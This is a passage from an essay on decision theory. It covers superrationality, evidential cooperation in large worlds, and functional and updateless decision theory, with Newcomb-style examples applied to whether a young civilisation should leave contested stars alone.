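Choices can also be correlated when nobody forecasts anything. In Oesterheld's adaptation of a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Hofstadter writes to 20 people and tells them that they all think alike about strange problems. Each must answer "cooperate" or "defect" without talking to the others. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2, and defecting gives the defector $5.

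| | Nobody else cooperates | Everyone else cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $0 | $38 |
| Defect | $5 | $43 |

This is the twin prisoner's dilemma with more players. Defecting always pays $5 more, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if all 20 people will probably answer alike, an evidentialist expects about $38 from cooperating and about $5 from defecting. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

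With so many players, even a fairly weak correlation can favor cooperating. Cooperating is better if it is evidence of at least 2.5 more cooperators among the other 19, which requires each of them to be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if you do.

The reason disappears if you already know what the others will do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own answer then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so evidential decision theory recommends defecting, as it would if he told you that they would all cooperate. If he tells every player what the others will do, nearly everyone defects, and they all end up poorer than if he had kept quiet.

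Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices. Large elections may be an exception. In an exercise from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, you value a win for candidate A at 100, a win for B at −100, and the act of voting at −1. You are 99.99% sure that one vote won't decide the election, so the effect of your vote is worth at most about 0.02. But you think 1–2% of A's supporters will make the same decision as you, for the same reasons. Evidential decision theory recommends voting if your vote is evidence of a turnout that makes A more than half a percentage point more likely to win.

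### Cooperation across a very large universe

In 2017, Oesterheld applied superrationality to civilisations that are too far apart to affect one another. This idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), starts from the premise that the universe is so large that it contains a vast number of other agents, some of whom think about cooperation much as we do. If so, our decision to help them is evidence that they help us.

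These agents must also care about what happens outside their own regions, because they cannot send each other anything. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* points out that many ethical theories give distance no moral importance. On those theories, suffering is bad wherever it happens. A civilisation that wanted only admission and stars for itself would have nothing to gain from ECL, because no distant agent could provide either.

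Finally, there must be gains from trade, meaning that agents can sometimes do more for one another's aims than for their own. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed most of the suffering in its region. It can remove a little more, which is worth 1 by its own standards, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents with other aims. Elsewhere, an agent who cares mainly about art has filled her region with it, and could relieve a great deal of suffering there with little loss to her own aims. Neither will ever learn what the other did, but if they reason alike, each can take its own generosity as evidence that the other is generous too.

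In its simplest form, the condition for cooperating is

N × Δ × b > c.

Under evidential decision theory, cooperating is worthwhile if NΔb > c, where N is the number of agents whose choices are correlated with ours, Δ is how much more likely each of them is to cooperate if we do, b is the benefit to our aims from each one that cooperates, and c is what we lose by cooperating. In one of Oesterheld's examples, 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us, but the remaining billion are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. Our cooperation is then evidence of 10 million more cooperators. If we lose 10 units of value by not settling other stars, this restraint is worthwhile as long as each additional cooperator contributes more than a millionth of a unit to our aims.

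But b may depend on N. Suppose each cooperator picks one other cooperator at random and gives it a benefit of B. With N cooperators, your chance of being picked by any one of them is about 1/N, so you can expect a benefit of about B/N from each. The condition becomes Δ × B > c, and the size of the universe no longer matters. If the choices are perfectly correlated, you should cooperate whenever the benefit you give is greater than what you give up. If Δ is only 1%, the benefit must be more than 100 times what you give up. So large numbers make up for weak correlation only if one act of cooperation can benefit many agents at once, as reducing suffering would if many agents wanted less of it everywhere.

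### Agents who share our aims

Some distant agents will have the same aims as the civilisation, and their cooperation sets those aims back. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) includes these agents by sorting all agents into types according to their aims and circumstances. When there are very many agents, what one agent loses through its own restraint hardly matters. Its decision depends on how much agents of other types would contribute to its aims, compared with how much agents of its own type would give up.

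This can make a huge difference to the example. Suppose that, besides the billion agents with other aims, 100 million share the civilisation's aims and are each 10 percentage points more likely to hold back if it does. Each one that holds back gives up stars worth 10 to those shared aims, so the expected loss is 100 million. To make up for it, the 10 million extra cooperators with other aims would each have to contribute more than 10, instead of a millionth.

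Our choices are probably most correlated with those of our near-copies, but near-copies are also the agents most likely to want what we want, so they have the least to trade with us. Oesterheld doubts that correlation is limited to near-copies, because agents with very different values can use the same decision theory. They can, but one agent's choice is not much evidence about another's unless they also apply the theory in similar ways.

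Treutlein calculates how the gains from cooperation change when agents think that most others share their own aims. In his model there are two types, which divide their resources between both sets of aims. With square-root returns, it takes four times the resources to produce twice the value. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. His formulas give these gains, compared with what each type would get if everybody pursued only their own aims:

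| Probability that another agent has the other type's aims | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 9% |

The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources. The square-root gains fall quickly because each type expects fewer helpers of the other type and gets less help from each one. Agents therefore gain most from ECL when their aims are easy to satisfy and they think that agents with quite different aims are common.

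### Agreeing on a compromise without talking

Even agents who are determined to cooperate have to decide how much to do for one another. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's aims is worth 1 to her. If one of them spends x units on Bob's aims, that is worth √(2x) to him. If both pursue only their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If Alice instead spends 1 unit on Bob's aims and Bob spends 2 on hers, she gets 11 and he gets about 3.86.

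Many other divisions would also benefit them both, and they can't discuss which to choose. Treutlein suggests that they might each think of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. This solution could serve as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. In this example, each would spend about 1.85 units on Bob's aims, giving Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84.

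Oesterheld proposed that cooperators all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, without favouring their own. Treutlein proves that they must all maximise the same sum to reach an outcome where no agent could be made better off without making another worse off. But he argues against choosing the weights just by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, because some agents could then be worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

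He also uses Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's act is the best one for it given what that act indicates about the others. The Nash bargaining solution can be one, but so can an outcome in which everyone pursues only their own aims. If the agents' choices are independent, only the selfish outcome remains an equilibrium. So the model shows that evidential reasoners could settle on a compromise, but it doesn't show that they would, and it assumes the correlation that makes a compromise possible.

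Compromises between more than two agents can also break down if some of them do better by cooperating only with each other. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents can help each other a lot, but a third can do little for either. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each without the third. A young civilisation with little to offer is in the third agent's position, so established cooperators might leave it out.

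Oesterheld argues that cooperators should help agents who can't repay them, because their choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can help them but whom they can't help. A civilisation that ignored weaker ones would then have evidence that stronger ones were ignoring its aims. But this argument gives the strongest civilisations little reason to be generous, unless they are unsure that they are the strongest.

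### Being alike and being modelled

If members of the cosmic host coordinate by modelling one another's choices, as Bostrom suggests, one member might work out that another will respect its wishes only if it does the same, and respect the other's wishes for that reason. This reciprocity is often called acausal trade. ECL needs only similarity between the agents, so Alice doesn't have to examine Bob or even know that he exists, as long as her choice is evidence about what agents like him do.

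Treutlein thinks that humans might be able to practise ECL, but that trade through mutual simulation is probably possible only for superhuman AI. The host could still model a young civilisation that can't model it in return. The civilisation would then have the same evidential reason for restraint that any other accurate forecast would give it.

Modelling can also remove the evidence that ECL relies on. Like the player who has talked to the postal worker, a host member that already knows exactly what the newcomer will do gets no further evidence about the newcomer from its own choice. The member might still have a reason to be generous if its generosity is evidence about other agents it hasn't modelled.

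ECL and acausal trade are harder to separate when agents are similar but not identical. To judge what Bob would do if she cooperated, Alice may have to think through his reasoning, which could include his thoughts about her reasoning. Treutlein therefore doubts that the two differ in principle.

### Is restraint only good news?

The standard objection to evidential decision theory also applies to restraint. In the earlier example, a smoker thinks that a gene causes both his taste for smoking and cancer. With smoking worth 1 to him and cancer worth −10, the evidential formula gave −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. It therefore favors abstaining, even though abstaining would only give him evidence that he lacks the gene and would not lower his risk of cancer.

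Oesterheld discusses a version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the apparently bad habit is actually good for people. In a study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. Researchers then discover a gene that makes people more likely both to chew gum and to get abscesses:

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
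| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Gum protects people whether or not they have the gene. But someone following evidential decision theory would refuse the gum if she didn't know whether she had the gene and based her probabilities on the original study.

Evidentialists reply with the tickle defence. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, the smoker can notice whether he has that desire (the "tickle"). Suppose he does, and it makes him 80% confident that he will get cancer. Acting on the desire gives him no further evidence, so he should use 0.8 for both acts. Smoking is then worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and abstaining is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8. If he has no such desire and his probability is 0.2, smoking is worth −1 and abstaining is worth −2. Either way, evidential decision theory now recommends smoking, as causal decision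 theory does.

Oesterheld compares this to finding wet grass when you know a sprinkler has been on. The sprinkler explains the wet grass, so the grass is no longer evidence of rain. Similarly, if someone refuses gum because she has read the study and applied evidential decision theory, that explains her refusal, and the refusal may give her no evidence about her genes.

The defence works only if people can notice every way the gene affects their choice. A gene might also influence how much someone worries about his health, or which arguments he finds convincing. He might then learn something about his genes only by seeing what he decides, and abstaining could still have the higher expected value under the evidential formula. He could also be wrong about his own desires.

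If the defence does work, it can also remove the evidential reason for restraint. Suppose the judges based their forecast on the civilisation's temperament, which the civilisation can observe. It sees that it is fairly cautious and concludes that it has a 70% chance of having been admitted. If its choice gives it no further evidence about whether it was admitted, holding back is worth 70 and taking the stars is worth 80. It has an evidential reason to hold back only if the forecast also reflects something it will learn about itself by deciding.

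The same is true of ECL. If distant agents are like us only because they evolved similar inclinations, and we can already tell how cooperative our own inclinations are, then cooperating gives us no further evidence about those agents. Δ is then zero, so the expected number of extra cooperators is also zero, however many agents there are.

Oesterheld thinks that ECL escapes this problem because the correlation comes from similar reasoning, not from a common cause such as a gene. Two copies of a program working on the same problem will get the same answer, and neither can observe the answer before working it out. This argument is convincing for exact copies, but less so for civilisations that evolved separately. Much of what they have in common might be sympathy, caution or a habit of returning favours, which each could notice in itself before deciding. To defend ECL, an evidentialist has to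 say that self-knowledge removes the correlation for the smoker but leaves some of it for distant cooperators. That could be right, but how much is left depends on how far their choices come from shared reasoning that they haven't finished.

### Which agents count as similar?

The evidence a choice provides depends on the reasons for it. In one of Oesterheld's examples, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it. This suggests that Bob, who has hurt his left arm, will bandage his left arm rather than his right. Similarly, a civilisation that holds back because it fears a later audit gets evidence about others who fear audits. If it holds back because of ECL, it gets evidence only about agents who have considered ECL or something like it, and these may be a tiny minority.

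This also prevents agents from making exceptions for themselves. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Other players have no reason to adopt that rule, but a player called Dana who thinks as Dennis does might adopt one that exempts Dana. Similarly, a young civilisation can't exempt itself from restraint and expect others to hold back.

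The strength of the correlation is much harder to estimate. The civilisation could consider only agents who evolved as it did and face almost the same choice about contested stars. Suppose there are a million of them and Δ is 0.5. Its restraint is then evidence of 500,000 more cooperators. Or it could consider every agent that has ever thought about cooperating with strangers. If there are a trillion of those and Δ is one in a billion, its restraint is evidence of only 1,000 more. Ideally it would add up the evidence over all agents, but these numbers are made up, and nobody knows how to estimate the real ones. Oesterheld thinks there may be a correct answer, but that finding it would require solving other open problems about how agents should reason and learn. Treutlein's model doesn't address the question.

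Some agents might be less likely to cooperate if we do. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to be common, partly because there is a limit to how many agents can do the opposite of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. With very many agents, the average correlation between two of them can't be much below zero, though it could be strongly positive. Our cooperation is therefore unlikely to reduce cooperation on a large scale, but the average correlation could still be almost exactly zero.

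It also matters whether our doubts about different agents are independent. If each of a billion agents has a separate 1% chance of being influenced in this evidential sense, we can be confident that about 10 million are. But we may instead doubt whether minds unlike ours are correlated with us at all. If our credence that they are is 1%, there is a 99% chance that our restraint comes with no extra cooperators, though the expected number is still 10 million.

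### What distant agents might want

Cooperating with distant agents also requires some idea of what they want. Oesterheld suggests looking for clues in how biological and cultural evolution shape values, and giving a value system less weight in our decisions if we are very unsure what it contains. The civilisation can't assume that distant agents would want it to leave the contested stars alone. They could never use those stars themselves, and some of them might prefer that the stars support happy lives or great art.

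Suppose the civilisation thinks there is a 60% chance that a typical cooperator wants the stars left alone, and a 40% chance that it wants just as strongly for somebody to use them. The expected benefit of restraint to that cooperator is a fifth of what it would be if the civilisation were certain that the cooperator wanted the stars left alone. If the percentages were reversed, ECL would favour taking the stars and using them for other agents' aims, even if nearby civilisations objected.

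Oesterheld's practical advice doesn't depend much on knowing exactly what distant agents want. He recommends cooperating with the agents we can affect, encouraging moral reflection and taking many different values seriously. He also wants to make sure our descendants, who should be better at working out what others want, practise this kind of cooperation. A civilisation that followed this advice would have some reason to respect its neighbours' objections, and to leave most of the stars unused until it knew more, provided it didn't lose too much by waiting.

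## Do functional and updateless decision theory give a better reason?

Evidential decision theory counts any correlation between the young civilisation's choice and the verdict, whereas functional decision theory counts only correlations that come from the agent's way of deciding. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. They argue that an agent should pick the output with the best results, taking into account that others may be computing the same function or predicting its output.

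### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the answer to the sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, because if one owner had bought a green calculator, the other calculator would still be pink. Causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what a calculator shows, for example, her note also depends on the sum.

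Calculators on Earth have a shared history, so their agreement might have an ordinary common cause. But if we found a calculator on the far side of the universe, we would probably conclude that aliens had discovered arithmetic for themselves. Two species might also arrive at the same decision theory independently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes more familiar ways for agents to share parts of their decision-making. Several AIs may run on the same base model, and organisms may share genes.

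Yudkowsky distinguishes a predictor from a gene that causes cancer by asking whether a causal decision theorist would want to bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor acts, because that would cause the million to be there. She would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, however early she could do it. The two problems do differ, but a causal decision theorist can explain this by what each commitment would cause, and she can still deny that the difference matters once the predictor has left.

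### Choosing an output

A functional decision theorist works through a choice in four steps:

1. She models the world with a variable for what her decision procedure outputs, given what she knows.
2. She works out what depends on that output. This includes her own act, and may include other people's forecasts of it.
3. For each possible output, she changes the variable and everything that depends on it, holds the rest fixed, and calculates the expected utility.
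4. She acts on the best output.

A causal decision theorist does much the same, but changes only her act and its effects.

Suppose the judges forecast the civilisation's choice by working through its reasoning, and are right 95% of the time. Under functional decision theory, changing the output of that reasoning also changes the likely forecast, so holding back is worth 95 and taking the stars is worth 15, as under evidential decision theory. But if the judges based their forecast on the chemistry of the civilisation's planet, a functional decision theorist would hold the forecast fixed, and taking the stars would be better by 10. For the same reason, she would smoke in the case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Neal notes that she should smoke even if the gene affects how people make decisions, because the choices of other people who use her decision rule don't affect her health.

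The theory also recommends paying the driver who rescued the hitchhiker. Once in town, the traveller considers what his procedure outputs when he knows he is there, because the driver tried to predict that output. If she predicts correctly 99% of the time, an output of "pay" is worth 989,010 and an output of "refuse" is worth 10,000. He is certain that he is safe, but when he supposes that his procedure outputs "refuse", he must also suppose that the driver probably left him in the desert. A civilisation that the judges had already admitted would leave the stars alone for the same reason. If the judges predict with 95% accuracy and the civilisation can still take the stars if they refuse to admit it, a procedure that holds back after admission is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 95.5, and one that takes the stars is worth 15.

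In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which comes from Gary Drescher, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You see the million. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and you would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, functional decision theory gives:

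Take one box on seeing the million: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that leaving the $1,000 here is exactly like paying the driver. They suspect that people who would pay her but take both boxes are responding to how the stories are told, because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. A causal decision theorist could draw the opposite conclusion, that without this moral feeling there is no reason to pay.

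### Keeping to a policy

Wei Dai proposed a closely related theory, updateless decision theory, in 2009, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A policy lists what the agent will do in response to each thing it might observe. For example, the civilisation's policy could be to leave the stars alone if the judges admit it and take them if they don't. The verdict determines which part of the policy applies, but the agent doesn't use it to choose a new policy. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state functional decision theory in terms of policies, though their examples don't require it.

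Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict its behaviour has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once he releases it, it can be stopped only if the AI pays $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is sure the AI would pay. A causal decision theorist would pay after the release to avoid the larger loss, so the researcher releases the virus. An updateless agent has a policy of refusing, so the researcher doesn't release it. The agent would refuse even if it saw that he had released the virus, because he would release it if he predicted that the agent would make an exception in that case.

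Choosing policies isn't enough if the agent still judges them only by their effects. Suppose the researcher bases his forecast on a copy of the AI's code that he stole last week. The AI could rewrite itself today so that it would never pay, but a causal decision theorist would see no reason to do this for the sake of the forecast, because the rewrite can't change the stolen copy. Updateless decision theory adds the idea that the stolen code, if the researcher ran it, would reason as the AI is reasoning now. If the AI decides to rewrite itself, so would the copy, and the researcher would foresee this. It therefore doesn't matter when the researcher got his evidence, as long as his forecast depends on the same reasoning.

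### Paying for good news

In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the AI has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the AI would pay him $100 million if he asked. He sends a message asking for the money only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI wouldn't. The message explains all this.

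An evidential decision theorist who gets the message reasons that if she pays, there is no scandal and she loses $100 million, and if she refuses, there is a scandal and she loses $150 million. So she pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. A researcher who knows this can ask her for money whenever there is no scandal, and her expected loss is

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million.

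An agent who would refuse hears from him only when there is a scandal, and her expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

A causal decision theorist refuses to pay because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. A functional decision theorist refuses because changing her procedure's output would change whether the message arrives, but not whether there is a scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the tickle defence doesn't help the evidentialist here, since she would pay even with perfect knowledge of her own motives. But she could avoid paying by choosing a policy before any message arrived, because the chance of a scandal is 0.4% whichever policy she chooses. The case therefore supports choosing policies at least as much as it supports functional decision theory.

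### The claim to do better than both rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares think their theory keeps what is attractive about each of its rivals:

| | Causal | Evidential (without the tickle defence) | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Gene that causes smoking and cancer | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Hitchhiker in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
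| Message about the scandal | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay |

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) also argue that functional decision theory solves the counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Damascus story, fleeing to Aleppo costs the equivalent of $1,000. A functional decision theorist expects Death to find her wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the money. A causal decision theorist whose deliberation settles at an equilibrium flees almost half the time. A random coin that Death couldn't predict would give him an even chance of surviving, but he would refuse to pay $1 for it because he already values his options as if he had that chance.

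They claim only that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. It can't do best in every situation, since someone could always punish people for following it. But they admit that fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone punishes anyone who acts as a copy of a particular functional decision theorist would. That theorist always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behavior.

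Sjölander complains that authors often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Among people who can already see the million, those who take both boxes end up richer. People who would leave the $1,000 do better only if we also count how likely each kind of person is to see a million. Causal decision theorists and their critics also disagreed about which comparison matters in the original Newcomb's problem.

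### What if the procedure had a different output?

What a procedure outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact. If your procedure outputs "take one box", then supposing that it outputs "take both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that there is no good account of such suppositions.

Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, doubts there is a good way to make these suppositions. Mathematicians who suppose something false in a proof accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. Functional decision theorists who did the same would have to conclude that, if their theory recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square. William MacAskill adds in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that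 if arithmetic were different, the laws of nature would be too, and there might be no atoms and therefore no boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. They add that agents only need to answer narrow questions, such as what a predictor would have forecast, and that people are already fairly good at this. Their reply helps someone who is still deliberating and doesn't yet know what her procedure will output, but it helps less once she knows that the output is "take one box" and wonders what would happen if she took both.

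Arbital describes two partial solutions. One adds logical facts to a causal model, but nobody has a general method for placing them. The other searches for proofs of what follows from each output, which sometimes gives strange results. Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which is at least true of some possible agents. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of the functional theory, reports the stronger objection that nobody could ever make these suppositions well defined, but offers no answer.

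### When do two systems run the same procedure?

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators are running the same procedure if the sign means the opposite there, and different procedures if it means what it means here. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. He argues that the same is true of an agent and its simulation, so what functional decision theory recommends depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

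On most philosophical accounts of when a physical system carries out a computation, one system can carry out many computations at once. MacAskill worries that part of the US economy might happen to match an agent's decision procedure. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice.

He also thinks the theory draws a sharp line where there is none. Suppose a gene affects both whether people take one box and whether the second box contains money. Functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose another agent looks at the gene and uses it to decide whether to put money in the second box. If this agent counts as a predictor, the theory recommends taking only one. Many cases lie between these two, with the agent understanding more or less of what it is doing, and at some point a tiny difference changes the recommendation.

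A defender could answer that dependence comes in degrees, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that it weakens as a predictor's model gets worse. Evidential decision theory's recommendation also changes at some exact level of accuracy. But we can measure accuracy, whereas nobody has explained how to measure the degree to which two systems share a procedure. Abram Demski, who researches these theories, replied to MacAskill that such problems affect other decision theories too, and that his own side is trying to face them directly. The blog post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing must be right if the predictor and the agent depend on the same procedure, but someone who accepts this still needs a way to tell whether that condition holds.

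### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection involves two open boxes, one of which you must take. The right box costs $100. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. Her chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice won't affect anyone else.

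Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a functional decision theorist takes the box with the bomb, because if her procedure output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb in the box. He thinks this breaks the basic rule that someone who knows exactly what each act would bring about should choose the act with the best result.

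Demski defends taking the bomb by asking how people come to face the boxes. People who would take the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb almost never see one, so they almost always save $100. People who would take the right-hand box always pay the $100. Before the prediction, the first policy has the higher expected value unless avoiding the bomb is worth more than $100 trillion trillion. Demski thinks we should judge a choice by the probabilities before the prediction, because a decision problem is incomplete unless it specifies how agents get into it.

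MacAskill objects that this standard ignores what people learn. Someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has discovered that she prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski replies that the best policy from the start was to eat whichever sandwich she turned out to like. That answers the sandwich case well, because following the policy also gives her the best lunch. The difficulty remains in the bomb case, where the best policy saves money for nearly everyone who follows it but kills the person looking at the bomb.

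Another commenter points out that the case depends on whether the predictor's simulation of you saw a bomb. If it didn't, the predictor never tested how you would respond to one, and functional decision theory also recommends the right-hand box. If it did, you might wonder whether you are the simulation, but MacAskill says that you will certainly burn if you take the left-hand box, which seems to rule this out.

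In a less exotic example from Schwarz, paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. According to the functional theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed, but he concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He thinks it would be better to build a causal decision theorist with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in.

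Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children. Having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so it recommends having them. One commenter replied that the story is contradictory if every ancestor chose exactly this way. Schwarz answered that he meant only that the father's choice was likely to match the son's, in which case the son makes himself miserable for the sake of an existence he already has.

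The young civilisation could face a mild version of the bomb. Suppose the judges admit only civilisations they expect to leave the stars alone even after being refused. If they mistakenly refused such a civilisation, functional decision theory would still require it to leave the stars alone, though it would gain nothing by doing so.

### What a distant host would have to model

Functional decision theory supports restraint towards a distant host only if the host's model depends on how the civilisation reasons. MacAskill gives an example of a predictor whose model doesn't depend on how you reason. In it, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where you come from. She isn't running your procedure or anything like it, so the functional theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested that its defenders could accept this. MacAskill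 thinks they would then lose much of the original motivation for the theory, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

Functional decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking the stars if the host sorts young civilisations by their chemistry or evolutionary history. If the host instead simulates the civilisation's deliberation or follows its arguments, functional decision theory recommends restraint even if the civilisation is certain that it is the original, whereas causal decision theory would recommend restraint only if the civilisation thought it might be the simulation.

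A host could also make a forecast without knowing anything about humanity in particular. It might reason that many civilisations come to adopt functional decision theory, and then work out what that theory recommends about contested stars. Its forecast would depend on the theory's output, however far away the host was, so a civilisation that followed the theory would have a reason to hold back. A statistical forecast could also give the civilisation a reason if many of those in the sample had reasoned as it does, but not if they had held back out of habit or timidity. Likewise, among distant agents who make no forecasts, only those who share our reasoning give us this kind of reason to cooperate.

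A civilisation may be unsure whether the forecast depends on its reasoning. If the forecast is 95% accurate, the civilisation should hold back when it is more than one-ninth confident that the forecast does, which is the same threshold as under Kment's theory. If the host's model were cruder and right only 60% of the time, the civilisation would have to be more than half confident, because restraint would be better by only 10 if the forecast depended on its reasoning and worse by 10 if it didn't. A host that has never observed us would probably have a crude model, unless it could work out our kind of reasoning for itself.

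### Norms from mutual reasoning

Andrew Critch, who proved that FairBots can cooperate, has suggested how norms might arise among civilisations that never interact. If two civilisations simulate each other, the simulations may never end. Critch thinks it is more efficient for each to write out arguments about the other, since arguments can be finite. He also thinks civilisations should spend less effort on bargains with particular partners and more on working out which norms civilisations in general would accept. He calls the result "acausal normalcy".

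Like FairBot's cooperation with its copy, this sounds circular. Critch appeals to a short result called Payor's lemma to show that it need not be. Consider the conditional "if there is a proof that we all keep the norm, then we all keep it", and suppose that the civilisations will all keep the norm if this conditional has a proof. Then:

1. If they all keep the norm, the conditional is true, because its second half is true.
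2. So anyone with a proof that they all keep the norm could also prove the conditional.
3. A proof of the conditional would lead them all to keep the norm. So if there is a proof that they all keep it, they do.
4. This is the conditional itself, which now has a proof. So they all keep the norm.

The proof works for any norm, including one that requires civilisations to use every star they can reach, so Critch needs other grounds for saying which norms are likely. He suggests that many of them require consent to cross a boundary, such as skin, a fence or a national border. On a cosmic scale, such a norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth. Critch thinks that human moral philosophy has long been working out rough versions of these norms, and that they probably allow civilisations time to reflect and disagree.

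A norm about boundaries would protect stars inside another civilisation's territory, but it might not protect an unoccupied cluster that others merely want left alone, since they may have no boundary around it. Civilisations also might not keep such norms. Critch notes that humans often treat one another badly, and strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey the norms either.

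## What should an agent do if it is unsure which decision theory is right?

The young civilisation may know all the arguments about Newcomb's problem and still not know which theory to believe. Often this won't matter, because the theories agree. When the judges watched what it did before they decided, restraint was better by 40 under both causal and evidential decision theory. The theories disagree when restraint can't affect the verdict. If the judges have already decided, using a forecast that is right 90% of the time, restraint is worse by 10 under causal decision theory and better by 70 under evidential decision theory.

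### Weighing the two answers

Robert Nozick, who introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, later proposed using both numbers. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, lectures he gave in 1991, he suggested giving each theory a weight and choosing the act with the best weighted total. If the evidential theory has weight e and the causal theory has the rest, the civilisation should hold back when

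70e > 10(1 − e), which means e > 1/8.

So restraint can win even if the causal theory has nearly seven-eighths of the weight. If the stars are worth c, restraint loses c according to the causal theory and gains 80 − c according to the evidential theory, so it wins when the evidential theory's weight, e, is more than c/80. That threshold is 1.25% if the stars are worth 1 and half if they are worth 40.

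The weights can mean two things. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) points out that Nozick thought both theories have force, and that the weights measure how much force each has. On this view, someone could be certain about everything relevant and still average the two. The weights could instead be credences, where one theory is correct and the agent is unsure which. The arithmetic is the same, but only the second reading is about uncertainty, and the rest of this section uses it.

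Functional decision theory can add to the case for restraint. Suppose the civilisation has a credence of 5% in evidential decision theory, 10% in functional decision theory and 85% in causal decision theory. If the forecast depends on the civilisation's reasoning, the first two theories both favour restraint by 70, and their combined 15% is above the threshold. If the judges instead based their forecast on the chemistry of the civilisation's planet, functional decision theory recommends the same action as causal decision theory, and the 5% credence in evidential decision theory is below the threshold.

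### Do people already hedge?

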